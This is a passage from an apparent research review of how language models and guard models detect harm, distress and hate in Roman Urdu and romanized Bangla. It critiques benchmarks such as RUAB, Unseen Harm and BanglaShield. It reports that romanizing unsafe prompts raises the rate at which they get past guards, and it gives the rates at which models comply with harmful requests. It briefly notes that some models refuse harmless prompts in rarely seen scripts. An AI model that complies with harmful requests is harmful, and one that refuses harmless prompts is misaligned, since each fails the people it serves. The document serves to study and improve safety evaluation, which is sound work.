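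Awan, Hamid and Alshalali (2026) used simple spelling normalization in *LEXF-ATT-XLM*, reducing "bohottt" ("very") to "bohot". They also describe 2022 work in which Bilal, Khan and others normalized the tweets in RU-HSD-30K partly by sound and reached an F1 of 88.5%. According to Zubair's thesis, that work showed that normalization made the classifier more reliable on data from another source, but the thesis gives no figures for the improvement.

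Normalization can also merge words that writers had spelled differently. In "usay chhor do" ("leave him alone"), a rule that reduces every repeated letter to one would change "chhor" ("leave") to "chor", which also means "thief". This could make a harmless request look like an accusation. Saeed and colleagues note that people already use "chor" for both words, so a classifier needs context to tell them apart even without normalization. But normalization would remove a useful clue from messages whose writers had included the second *h*.

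### Learning the script or learning the dataset

As with the early Hinglish tweets, the training and test comments in PURUTT come from the same collection. Saeed and colleagues didn't collect the writers' identities, for privacy reasons, so later researchers can't prevent the same person's comments from appearing in both sets. Neither Saeed's team nor Zubair's describes removing duplicates or near-duplicates.

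Duplicates alone probably wouldn't explain Mistral's result. If a fifth of the toxic test comments closely matched training comments and Mistral caught them all, its overall recall of 90% would still mean it caught 87.5% of the rest. Shared topics and labelling habits are harder to quantify and could matter more. Hussain and colleagues, for example, found that neutral words such as "video", "cam" and "face" sometimes made their models more likely to label a comment offensive. Associations like these might help a model within one collection of comments but mislead it in another.

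Zubair and colleagues didn't test their models on a second dataset, and they list this as a limitation. Bilal, Khan and colleagues (2023) tested other models this way in *Roman Urdu Hate Speech Detection Using Transformer-Based Model for Cyber Security Applications*. The table shows F1 on held-out text from the original dataset and on text from a second dataset.

| Model | Same dataset | Another dataset |
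|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 87.2% | 78.5% |
| BiLSTM | 87.9% | 78.8% |
| CNN | 88.1% | 78.7% |
| BiLSTM with attention | 88.5% | 79.5% |
| Transformer | 97.3% | 79.6% |

The Transformer's lead over the next-best model shrank from almost 9 points on the original dataset to 0.2 on the other. Its 97.3% on the original dataset also looks unusually high. Awan and colleagues identify that dataset as RU-HSD-30K with additional text, and their own, more elaborate model scored 88.8% on RU-HSD-30K.

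Unfamiliar spellings may have caused the drop, but the topics and the annotators' definition of hate may also have differed. All five models still scored close to 80%, so some of what they had learned applied outside the dataset they were trained on.

PURUTT could help separate these explanations because it has the same comments and labels in both Urdu script and Roman Urdu. Zubair used only the Roman Urdu half, but researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on each half and test both on the same held-out comments in Roman Urdu. Both copies would learn the annotators' standards and the usual topics, but only one would be fine-tuned on romanized spellings. If the two scored about the same, most of the gain from fine-tuning would come from learning the labels. A large gap would show that the model also needed labelled examples in Roman Urdu.

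## Language models judging harm in Roman Urdu

A platform without labelled Roman Urdu comments can skip training and ask a general-purpose language model whether each message is harmful. Two studies tested this zero-shot approach and reached different conclusions about the effect of Latin script. Jamil and Rafi (2026), in *Code-Switching as a Safety Failure Mode in Large Language Models*, found that models recognized suicidal thoughts less often in Roman Urdu than in English. Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026), in *Unseen Harm*, found that models labelled posts more consistently in Roman Urdu than in Urdu script. Both findings could be correct because the studies compared Roman Urdu with different baselines.

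### The same message in three forms

Jamil and Rafi built the Roman Urdu Adversarial Benchmark (RUAB). Its messages sound ordinary and, despite its name, are not written to trick a model. It has 100 messages in each of four categories: passive suicidal ideation (thoughts of no longer living, without a plan to act), psychological distress without suicidal intent, threats or intimidation, and coercion or emotional manipulation. Each message appears in English, Roman Urdu mixed with some English, and pure Roman Urdu. The table shows a harmless sentence in those three forms and in a fourth that the benchmark doesn't include.

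| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| English | I'm worried about my exam results |
| Mixed Roman Urdu | mujhe exam ke result ki tension hai |
| Pure Roman Urdu | mujhe imtihaan ke nateeje ki fikar hai |
| Urdu script (not in RUAB) | مجھے امتحان کے نتیجے کی فکر ہے |

The researchers wrote the messages with machine help, and three bilingual speakers checked that the versions sounded authentic and kept the same meaning. The team also evened out the most extreme spelling differences.

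Seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each received all 1,200 versions, with an English instruction to answer YES if the message contained any safety-relevant risk and NO otherwise. The correct answer was always YES, so the test measures only recall.

| Model | Average, English | Average, mixed | Average, pure | Suicidal ideation, English | Suicidal ideation, mixed | Suicidal ideation, pure |
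|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
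| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 recognized 81 of the 100 messages about suicidal thoughts when they were written in English, 53 in pure Roman Urdu and only 30 in mixed Roman Urdu. All seven models did worse on the mixed versions than on the English ones, by 7 to 51 points. For every model except GPT-4o mini, the 95% confidence intervals for the two scores didn't overlap. The drops in pure Roman Urdu were smaller, and only Claude Haiku and Grok 4.1 Fast had clearly separate intervals. Comparing intervals ignores that each message appears in every version, so a test that counted changed verdicts might have confirmed more of these drops.

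The averages over all four categories are much less uniform. Jamil and Rafi write that recall was consistently highest in English, but three of the seven models had a higher average in pure Roman Urdu. GPT-4o mini rose from 0.72 to 0.80, GPT-4o from 0.53 to 0.57 and Grok 4 Fast from 0.72 to 0.73. Only Claude Haiku and Grok 4.1 Fast fell by more than the margin of error, so the claim of a consistent decline is too strong. They also write that recall dropped most in smaller, faster models, but GPT-4o mini gained the most. Their suggestion that reasoning helps has slightly better support, since the Grok model that reasons lost less recall than the one that doesn't. However, the two are different versions, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

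### Mild messages and no harmless ones

Because the average weights the four categories equally, recall for the other three combined can be calculated from it. From English to pure Roman Urdu, this recall rose from about 64% to 75% for GPT-4o mini and from 39% to 46% for GPT-4o, but fell from 26% to about 5% for Claude Haiku.

The English scores are probably low because some of the messages are mild. One distress message describes feeling overwhelmed by other people's expectations, and one coercion message describes somebody who treats disagreement as needless drama. The instruction's criterion was "severe emotional distress needing support", so NO would be a reasonable answer to the first and perhaps also to the second. The translations may also differ in strength. The pure Roman Urdu version of the distress message calls the burden "hadd se zyada" ("beyond the limit"), which is arguably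 stronger than the English.

A higher score in Roman Urdu could therefore mean that a model understood more, or that it flagged more messages of every kind. RUAB has no harmless messages, so it can't be used to measure false alarms, and a model that always answered YES would get a perfect score. This is a realistic concern for Roman Urdu because GPT-3.5 raised many false alarms in Zubair's test.

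Jamil and Rafi counted a refusal as a correct detection and an empty or off-format answer as a miss. A model that ignored the instruction and replied to a suicidal message with sympathy and a helpline number would therefore get the same score as one that answered NO. The paper doesn't give the number of refusals or off-format answers, so it isn't clear how much they affected Claude Haiku's results.

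RUAB's biggest limitation for the question of script is that it lacks a fourth form, with the messages written in Urdu script. A model that misses a message in Roman Urdu might miss it in Urdu script too, because its safety training was mostly in English. RUAB can therefore show that a model serves Roman Urdu writers worse than English writers, but it can't show that Latin letters are the reason.

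### When a distress message goes unnoticed

Many people in Pakistan write about private matters in Latin letters, and developers have begun building support tools for them. *An AI-Powered Culturally Aware Chatbot for Stress Detection and Wellness Support* (2026) describes Sukoon, a chatbot for Pakistani university students that answers in English and Roman Urdu. Sukoon assigned the right stress level in every simulated case, covering exams, family, money and teachers, but its developers have not yet tested it with a representative sample of students.

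If a tool like this relied on Claude Haiku 4.5 to spot suicidal thoughts, RUAB's figures would mean 19 misses per 100 messages in English and 70 per 100 in mixed Roman Urdu. RUAB tests only the label, and a chatbot that mislabels a message might still respond kindly and suggest getting help. *VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026) instead evaluates answers to indirect expressions of suicide, self-harm and distress, using 10,003 prompts based on Singaporean sources and public datasets. It tested five systems and found that the same answers matched some reference policies better than others. Practitioners also disagree about the right response, so a yes-or-no label simplifies the task considerably.

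A model can also understand a romanized message and still judge it wrongly. In their health-message study, which covers Hindi but not Urdu, Khullar and colleagues had GPT-5.1 read Qwen3-32B's reasoning as it sorted romanized messages by urgency. In 73% of its errors on real Hindi messages, Qwen had adequately understood the message but chosen the wrong label. In Telugu this was true of only 26% of errors, and in most of the rest Qwen had failed to understand the message.

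Converting romanized text to native script can improve a model's overall score but make it miss more urgent messages. In a study by Khullar and colleagues, when GPT-4o converted every romanized message and reasoned about it before choosing a label, its overall score rose by about 2 points, but the share of emergencies it recognized fell from 64.3% to 51.7%. Converting only the messages that GPT-4o had first labelled too vague to judge raised that share to 69.3%. A developer who wants to catch more distress messages in Roman Urdu should check recall on those messages separately, because a higher overall score could hide a decline.

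### Comparing a post with its translation

Kara-Isitt and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of all 205 papers from nine editions of a leading workshop on online abuse and found none about Urdu. They then tested five models on about 4,500 posts from five existing datasets, three in Urdu script, one in Roman Urdu and one in Roman Urdu mixed with English. Each model labelled every post as hate, offensive or normal, then translated it into English and labelled its own translation.

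The team calculated two rates from these pairs of labels. **Label instability** is the share of posts whose label changed between the original and the translation. The **Missed-in-Urdu** rate is the share that a model labelled hate or offensive in English but normal in the original. Four invented posts show the difference:

| Label for original | Label for translation | Counts as unstable | Counts as Missed-in-Urdu |
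|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Offensive | Yes | Yes |
| Hate | Normal | Yes | No |
| Offensive | Hate | Yes | No |
| Normal | Normal | No | No |

| Model | Label instability | Missed-in-Urdu | All other label changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.9% | 4.3% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.3% | 3.6% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4o | 18.0% | 2.4% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.3% | 6.5% | 20.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.6% | 9.9% | 21.7% |

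The last column, calculated from the other two, includes posts that a model flagged only in the original and posts whose label changed between hate and offensive. These posts account for most of the instability in every model. The two small open-weight models were clearly less stable than the three commercial ones. About two-fifths of the posts were in Latin letters, so neither rate describes Urdu script alone.

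The Missed-in-Urdu rate is a share of all posts, including harmless ones, and uses the label for the English translation as the correct answer, so it is not a true miss rate. If a model failed to recognize an insult in both languages, its labels would agree and the post would count as neither unstable nor missed.

GPT-4o seems to have often missed hate in both the original and English. Of the posts that human annotators had labelled as hate, all five models called 1,216 normal in the original. GPT-4o's Missed-in-Urdu rate of 2.4% amounts to only about 109 posts, so it must have called well over 1,000 of those 1,216 normal in English as well.

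Some of the human labels are also doubtful. In the Roman Urdu dataset, HS-RU-20, the label "H" means hostile, but Kara-Isitt and colleagues treated it as hate. According to *Hate Speech Detection in Roman Urdu*, only 833 of the dataset's 3,570 hostile tweets are hateful, and the rest are offensive. Its guidelines' examples of offensive speech include a sentence saying that a decision to go to war had left many people homeless. A model that called this normal would be right by most definitions. Kara-Isitt and colleagues acknowledge that annotator bias could explain some of the disagreements, and they haven't reviewed the 1,216 posts by hand.

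### How much comes from translation

A label can change because a model reads Urdu poorly or because the translation has a different tone. To check this, the team translated 125 of the posts with Google Translate and NLLB-200, an open translation model, and gave the translations to the three commercial models. Instability was 12.0% to 15.2% with Google's translations, close to the 9.6% to 14.4% with the models' own, but 19.2% to 24.8% with NLLB-200's.

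Claude also gave different labels to the two English translations of the same post in 13.6% of cases, and Gemini did so in 23.2%. Labels changed less often between the original post and the model's own translation, at 9.6% for Claude and 12.8% for Gemini. Changing the English wording was therefore enough to change many labels, even with no Urdu in the input. This makes it hard to accept the paper's conclusion that the models missed posts because of how they respond to the script and not because they failed to understand the text.

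The study's English control doesn't resolve the problem. The team reported 0% instability on 1,000 English posts, but those posts needed no translation, so the result had to be zero. Paraphrasing the English posts, or translating them into another language and back, would have given a useful baseline.

### Does the Latin script help?

All five models had the lowest instability on the two datasets in Latin letters. Kara-Isitt and colleagues suggest that Roman Urdu may share more words and tokens with English than Urdu script does. They call the pattern suggestive because it is based on one dataset of each kind.

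People originally wrote the tweets in HS-RU-20 in Roman Urdu, although the paper describes them as Roman Urdu equivalents of posts in Urdu script. The posts in Urdu script came from other datasets, with different writers and topics. HS-RU-20's creators deleted emojis and hashtags and replaced variant spellings with standard ones, which removed much of what makes Roman Urdu difficult. They also deliberately favored tweets that might be offensive, so 71% of the dataset is hostile. The mixed dataset came from a study of emotions, and Kara-Isitt and colleagues had to convert its labels into categories of harm.

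Differences in the mix of posts could produce the same pattern even if script had no effect. Suppose a model changes its label on 10% of clear-cut posts and 40% of borderline ones. Its instability would be 13% on a dataset where one post in ten is borderline and 22% where four in ten are.

Even if translation affects the models' labels for Roman Urdu less, those labels may be less stable in other ways. When Khullar and colleagues had Qwen3-32B label the same health messages at five levels of output randomness, its labels changed more often for romanized messages than for native-script ones. Four strong models also all gave the same label to only 56.8% of romanized messages, compared with 66.5% of native-script ones.

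Some experimental evidence supports the idea that sharing an alphabet with English helps. *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared models that read several languages in their usual scripts, in romanized form, in phonetic symbols or in a substitution cipher. The cipher gave the languages a common set of characters without showing which sounds they shared. Romanization did best in 11 of 12 tests, which covered recognizing names, identifying parts of speech and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The survey *Scripts Through Time* (2026) attributes this to the combination of a small character set and information about sounds, and adds that longer shared tokens help a model make fuller use of its vocabulary. But Jung and colleagues pretrained each model on the form of text they then tested, so their models had practice with romanized text that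 a commercial model may lack.

Other evidence suggests that fewer or more familiar tokens aren't enough for models to handle romanized text well. *5-Dialects-BN* (2026) found that romanized Bangla used fewer tokens but gave worse results with all seven models tested. By contrast, *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) cites RomanSetu, a system that matched native-script performance on a range of tasks with a half to a quarter of the tokens. With some tokenizers, such as the one in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, romanizing text doesn't reduce the token count.

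*Evaluating Large Language Models on Urdu Idioms* (2025) found that translations from Urdu script preserved meaning better than translations from Roman Urdu. RUAB's results don't fit the token explanation well either. If sharing words with English made harm easier to recognize, models should have done better on the mixed messages than on the pure ones, but for suicidal ideation all seven did worse.

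### Accuracy in the two scripts

Scores against human labels are more informative than agreement with a translation. In *Prompt-driven Detection of Offensive Urdu Language using Large Language Models*, Maab, Haider and Yamagishi (2026) asked models to label 10,000 YouTube comments in Roman Urdu and 5,670 posts in Urdu script as abusive or not. About half of each set was abusive. The table gives macro-F1 scores for prompts with no examples and with four examples.

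| Model | Roman Urdu, no examples | Urdu script, no examples | Roman Urdu, four examples | Urdu script, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.0 | 86.3 | 86.2 | 88.8 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 79.2 | 78.9 | 82.5 | 81.2 |
| Llama-3 70B | 72.1 | 72.8 | 74.6 | 78.5 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 66.2 | 67.0 | 68.6 | 72.5 |
| Llama-3 8B | 66.0 | 47.8 | 68.1 | 68.7 |

Without examples, four of the five models had scores on the two sets that differed by no more than a point. Llama-3 8B scored 18 points higher on Roman Urdu, but four examples closed the gap, so it probably had more trouble with the task than with the script. The two sets contain different posts, so a difference in difficulty could hide a real effect of script. Still, the results give little reason to expect a large advantage for either script.

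Maab and colleagues also varied the script of the instruction while keeping the posts the same. On a set of Roman Urdu tweets, GPT-4 had a macro-F1 of 92.2 with an English instruction, 84.5 with one in Roman Urdu and 87.8 with the same Urdu instruction in Urdu script. Llama-3 70B scored slightly higher with the Roman Urdu instruction (70.8) than with the Urdu-script one (68.9). These results show that the effect of an instruction's script can vary between models, but they don't measure how the script of a harmful message affects a model's judgment of it.

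### A test that could settle the question

RUAB provides good evidence that several models recognized suicidal ideation less often in mixed Roman Urdu than in English. *Unseen Harm* shows that translating a post often changes a model's label, especially with small open-weight models. Neither study gives a model the same Urdu message in both scripts.

RUAB's scores don't show whether Latin letters make Urdu easier or harder for a model to judge, because they don't measure its performance in Urdu script. Suppose a model recognizes 95% of distress messages in English and 80% in Roman Urdu. Latin letters would be helping if it recognized 65% in Urdu script, but hurting if it recognized 90%.

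A paired test to distinguish these cases could work as follows:

1. Researchers collect Roman Urdu messages as people typed them, without correcting the spelling. About half are harmful, including distress, threats and hate. The rest are harmless messages on similar subjects, such as ordinary complaints about exams.
2. Urdu speakers write out each message in Urdu script with the same words, including any English ones. Other speakers label the two versions separately, and the researchers set aside messages whose meaning has changed.
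3. Each model judges both versions several times under the same instruction. The researchers record refusals and off-format answers separately from YES and NO.
4. They compare recall and false-alarm rates between the scripts and count how many verdicts changed in each direction.

If false-alarm rates were similar, lower recall in Roman Urdu than in Urdu script would show that Latin letters make harm harder to recognize, while higher recall would support the suggestion that they help. If models scored about the same in both scripts but worse than on an English translation, the problem would lie mainly in the language. Testing pure Urdu messages and messages mixed with English in both scripts would also separate the effect of English words from that of the alphabet.

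The test would need more messages per category than RUAB has. Suppose Latin letters cause a model to miss 10% of all harmful messages, which it would otherwise catch, but help it catch another 5% it would otherwise miss. Recall would fall by 5 points, and researchers would need roughly 470 harmful messages for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

The two-script corpus PURUTT already supplies much of the material for toxic comments, but it wasn't designed to cover distress. RUAB's messages could fill part of that gap if someone wrote them out in Urdu script and added harmless counterparts.

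The test should also use newer models, because every model in RUAB and *Unseen Harm* now has a successor. Kara-Isitt and colleagues had to leave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B out of their translation check because they could no longer access either model through the services they had used.

Newer models don't necessarily do better. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, includes results for Urdu, with higher scores for safer answers. Qwen 3.5-4B scored 3.18, higher than the older and larger Qwen 3-8B (2.98), but Gemma 4-31B scored 3.81, lower than the older and smaller Gemma 3-12B (4.04). Self-harm was the lowest-scoring category for nine of the ten models.

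## Guard models tested on Bangla in two scripts

Bangla, also called Bengali, has roughly 250 million speakers. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models and three guard models on the same 2,049 prompts in Bangla script and in Latin letters. On average, the language models missed 47.0% of the unsafe prompts in Bangla script and 63.4% in romanized form. Romanization roughly doubled the miss rates of two guards, PolyGuard and IndicGuard. Meta's Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer unsafe prompts in romanized form, but it also flagged many more harmless ones.

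### The prompts and their labels

The team collected 10,245 Bangla prompts from six sources and kept a fifth for testing. Five are safety datasets. One of them, XSafety, comes from *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023), which found Bangla among the three least safe languages for models at the time. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) covers 12 Indian languages. BanglaSafe, the dataset behind *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (Islam, Lia and colleagues, 2026), contains prompts written in Bangla from Bangladeshi court records and news reports. Most of the other unsafe prompts were translated or adapted from English.

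| Source | Safe | Offensive | Harmful | Severe | Total in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinguaSafe | 88 | 103 | 204 | 287 | 682 |
| Product reviews | 576 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 576 |
| XSafety | 0 | 160 | 280 | 80 | 520 |
| BanglaSafe | 0 | 6 | 14 | 88 | 108 |
| IndicSafe | 34 | 28 | 28 | 10 | 100 |
| MultiJail | 0 | 17 | 12 | 34 | 63 |
| Total | 698 | 314 | 538 | 499 | 2,049 |

The safety datasets contain few harmless prompts, so the team added negative product reviews and used ten templates to turn them into customer-support questions.

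"Offensive" prompts are insulting, provocative or discriminatory but don't ask for harmful help. "Harmful" prompts ask for help that carries a low or medium risk, and "severe" prompts ask for help that could have grave consequences. The team assigned labels by writing a rule for each category in each source, not by judging each prompt individually, so every XSafety prompt filed under mental health became "harmful" and every one filed under physical harm became "severe". All three labels count as unsafe in the miss rate.

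Each prompt then appeared in three forms. One of the harmless prompts, a complaint about a purchase, ends with these words:

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| English meaning | How do I ask for help? |
| Bangla script | কীভাবে সহায়তা চাইব? |
| Romanized | kibhabe sohayota chaibo? |
| Code-mixed | কীভাবে for চাইব? |

Bodhan AI's translation model, *Indic Translate*, produced the romanized versions. It was instructed to change only the script, and it kept the words and their order. It wrote "kibhabe" for "how", where many people would type "kivabe".

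For the code-mixed versions, software replaced about 40% of the words in each prompt with English, Hindi or Urdu ones. The new words were English in 60% of the prompts, Hindi in 25% and Urdu in 15%, each in its own script. The prompts therefore stay largely in Bangla script, unlike Hinglish or the mixed Roman Urdu in RUAB. They can also be ungrammatical, as in the example, where the software put "for" where "help" belongs. The language models' average miss rate on these versions was 49.1%, close to the 47.0% for pure Bangla script, but this is weak evidence of how they would handle Bangla and English typed together in Latin letters.

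### Six language models as classifiers

Each language model received an English instruction to label the prompt as safe, offensive but not harmful, harmful or severe.

| Model | Miss rate, Bangla script | Miss rate, romanized | False-alarm rate, Bangla script | False-alarm rate, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4% | 49.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.2% | 60.7% | 0.6% | 3.7% |
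| Command A+ | 49.2% | 87.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.8% | 61.2% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8% | 54.4% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| TigerLLM 9B | 47.6% | 67.4% | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| Average | 47.0% | 63.4% | 0.8% | 1.9% |

Five of the six models missed clearly more unsafe prompts when the text was romanized. Cohere's Command A+ classified almost nine in ten unsafe prompts as safe. TigerLLM specializes in Bangla, but its miss rate rose by 20 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the best of the six in Bangla script but lost 19 points on romanized prompts.

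The test used each prompt in both scripts, so the team could also count how often a model's verdict changed. Command A+ labeled 12.7% of all prompts correctly in Bangla script but incorrectly in romanized form, while the reverse happened for only 0.7%. For Gemma 4, the figures were 3.1% and 2.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The models also had trouble telling the three unsafe labels apart. Their average macro-F1 over the four labels was 38.4% in Bangla script and 30.7% in romanized form, and TigerLLM never used the label "severe". The scores were low partly because the instruction named the labels without defining them, which left the boundary between "harmful" and "severe" unclear. The miss rate is less affected because any of the three unsafe labels counts as a detection.

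Gemma 4 may have stayed steady because it handles romanized Bangla better than the other models do. But Bodhan AI built its transliteration model on a smaller member of the Gemma 4 family, so the spellings may have been unusually familiar to Gemma 4. Madhani and colleagues' language identifier had a similar advantage on machine-romanized text. Testing Gemma 4 on prompts that people had typed would show which explanation is right.

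### PolyGuard and IndicGuard

The guard models return only "safe" or "unsafe", so their results cover misses and false alarms but not severity. The last two columns, calculated from the others, give the share of unsafe prompts flagged minus the share of safe prompts flagged. A guard that flags at random would score 0, and a perfect one would score 100.

| Guard | Miss rate, Bangla script | Miss rate, romanized | False-alarm rate, Bangla script | False-alarm rate, romanized | Difference, Bangla script | Difference, romanized |
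|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 60.4% | 2.3% | 5.6% | 65.0 | 34.0 |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 62.9% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 59.1 | 32.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 51.8% | 1.0% | 19.8% | 41.7 | 28.4 |

PolyGuard and IndicGuard were better than most of the language models at catching unsafe prompts in Bangla script, but they lost that advantage when the prompts were romanized. For severe prompts, PolyGuard's miss rate rose from 16% in Bangla script to 45% in romanized form, and IndicGuard's rose from 16% to 52%.

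Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) built *PolyGuard* by using LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The training data was 1.91 million pairs of prompts and answers in 17 languages, including Hindi and Arabic but not Bangla. About 1.47 million pairs were machine-translated from an English safety dataset, and the rest came from real conversations with chatbots. On one dataset, PolyGuard's F1 was 85.1% for text that mixes languages and 87.9% for English. The researchers report no test on romanized text.

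Bramhecha and colleagues trained IndicGuard on Bangla, using 25,007 machine-translated examples. It is built on a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. IndicGuard had an F1 of 0.88 on their own Bangla prompts. On the BanglaShield prompts, its macro-F1 was 0.76 in Bangla script and 0.57 when the prompts were romanized.

PolyGuard's results suggest that the lack of romanized training examples only partly explains both drops. Neither paper describes adding any such examples, although PolyGuard's real conversations may contain some by chance. PolyGuard had no Bangla translations in its training data in either script, yet it caught 67% of the unsafe prompts in Bangla script. IndicGuard, trained on 25,007 translated Bangla examples, caught 70% and raised more false alarms. A guard can evidently do fairly well in a written form missing from its safety data, as long as the underlying language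 model can already handle that form. Qwen2.5 apparently handles Bangla script well enough for safety training in other languages to carry over, but it handles romanized Bangla much less well.

IndicGuard's results on other languages also suggest that an unfamiliar script hurts its performance more than an unfamiliar language does. Bramhecha and colleagues tested it on six languages left out of its training data, including Assamese, Nepali and Konkani. Its F1 on prompts in these languages ranged from 0.75 to 0.84, compared with an average of 0.88 for the ten Indian languages it was trained on. Five of the six normally use Devanagari, and Assamese uses nearly the same letters as Bangla. IndicGuard therefore lost 4 to 13 points on new languages in familiar scripts, compared with 19 points when a language from its training data was written in Latin letters. The comparison is rough because the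 two losses come from different test sets and related languages share many words.

Poor translation is a less likely cause of the drop. When Kumar and colleagues removed low-quality translations from PolyGuard's training data, the version based on Qwen2.5 got worse on most of their benchmarks, while a version based on another model improved. Translation may even have made the drop look larger by raising the scores in Bangla script. Most of the unsafe test prompts are translations, so they probably resemble IndicGuard's training examples until they are romanized.

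Kabir and colleagues did not test Qwen2.5 or Gemma 3 without the guard training. If romanizing the prompts hurt the plain models' performance as much as the guards', the problem would lie mainly in pretraining. If it hurt them much less, fine-tuning on native-script text would be a more likely cause. The six language models in the benchmark can't settle this because they are different models, and most are much larger.

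### Llama Guard 3 and the cost of more flags

Llama Guard 3's miss rate fell from 57.3% on Bangla script to 51.8% on romanized Bangla, while every other system's rose. But its false-alarm rate rose from 1.0% to 19.8%, so the lower miss rate alone does not show that it handles romanized Bangla better. The counts below are calculated from these percentages.

| | Bangla script | Romanized | Change |
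|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts flagged (of 1,351) | 577 | 651 | +74 |
| Safe prompts flagged (of 698) | 7 | 138 | +131 |
| Share of unsafe prompts flagged | 42.7% | 48.2% | +5.5 points |
| Share of safe prompts flagged | 1.0% | 19.8% | +18.8 points |
| Difference | 41.7 | 28.4 | −13.3 points |

Llama Guard 3 caught 74 more unsafe prompts but also wrongly flagged 131 more safe ones. It had become more likely to flag any prompt and worse at telling unsafe prompts from safe ones.

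The results for severe prompts support this reading. If the guard had recognized romanized prompts as well as before and had also flagged a random 19% of those it would otherwise have passed, its catch rate for severe prompts would have risen from 63.5% to about 70%. The actual rate was 63.1%, so the guard had probably become worse at recognizing them, and the extra flags hid the loss.

The false alarms would matter more on a platform, where unsafe messages are much rarer than in this test. If 100 of 10,000 messages were unsafe, Llama Guard 3 would catch about 43 of them in Bangla script and wrongly flag about 99 harmless ones. In romanized Bangla, it would catch about 48 and wrongly flag about 1,960, so only one in 42 flagged messages would be unsafe.

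Meta's documentation for *Llama Guard 3 8B* does not list Bangla as a supported language. Meta added harmless multilingual prompts to the training data to reduce false alarms, and in its own tests the guard wrongly flagged 2% to 6% of safe text in seven languages other than English. That training may not carry over to romanized Bangla. In another setting, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that some language models refused harmless prompts in scripts that are poorly represented in training data.

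Kabir and colleagues don't report which safe prompts Llama Guard 3 flagged. Since 576 of the 698 safe prompts came from product reviews and only ten templates, the guard may have misclassified one or two recurring phrases. If so, the rate on a wider range of harmless messages could be lower or higher than 19.8%.

A platform could also raise the guard's threshold for flagging a message, since Llama Guard 3 can return a probability that the message is unsafe. This would reduce the false alarms but also lose some of the 651 catches. If a higher threshold brought false alarms on romanized text back to 1%, the miss rate would probably be higher than in Bangla script, as it was for PolyGuard and IndicGuard. Kabir and colleagues used only the guard's "safe" or "unsafe" labels, so the published results don't include this comparison.

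Judging guards only by how much harmful help gets through can also hide how often they flag harmless prompts. The team estimated how often the six language models would have complied with harmful and severe requests if a guard had first screened the prompts. For romanized prompts, the average compliance rate was 34.0% without a guard, 22.6% with IndicGuard, 22.5% with PolyGuard and 19.3% with Llama Guard 3. A developer who looked only at these numbers would choose Llama Guard 3 for romanized Bangla, even though it flagged a fifth of the harmless prompts. In Bangla script, Llama Guard 3 was the weakest of the three filters, with a compliance rate of 27.5%.

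### Failing to understand and failing to flag

A model may miss a harmful romanized prompt because it can't read the text, or because it reads the text but doesn't classify it as harmful. Fixing the first problem would require training on more romanized text of any kind, while the second would require better safety training. The labels alone aren't enough to tell which problem caused a miss, but the language models' own answers provide some clues.

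Kabir and colleagues had all six language models act as ordinary assistants and answer the 1,351 unsafe prompts in each of the three forms. They counted a useful answer as correct for offensive prompts, since these don't ask for harmful help. For harmful or severe requests, the correct response was a refusal, a safe redirection or information that only reduced harm. Two other language models judged the answers, and a third settled disagreements.

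| Model | Offensive prompts answered well, Bangla script | Offensive prompts answered well, romanized | Harmful and severe requests complied with, Bangla script | Harmful and severe requests complied with, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.5% | 85.4% | 37.2% | 40.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.3% | 79.6% | 37.3% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.7% | 83.8% | 44.2% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.4% | 73.3% | 24.3% | 29.6% |
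| Command A+ | 71.0% | 25.2% | 32.0% | 17.8% |
| TigerLLM 9B | 75.8% | 32.8% | 39.8% | 21.9% |

Command A+ complied with 17.8% of the harmful and severe requests in romanized Bangla, down from 32.0% in Bangla script. It probably complied less because it didn't understand the romanized prompts, since the share of offensive prompts it answered well also fell, from 71.0% to 25.2%. Those prompts were fine to answer, so it should still have handled them if it had recognized the harmful requests and refused them. It also labeled 87.8% of the unsafe prompts safe, which fits the same explanation. TigerLLM shows the same pattern.

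Its answers to harmful and severe requests also support this. When the requests were romanized, the judges rated about 69% of the answers appropriate and counted 18% as compliance. At least 13% therefore neither handled the request properly nor complied with it, as we would expect if the model was answering a different question.

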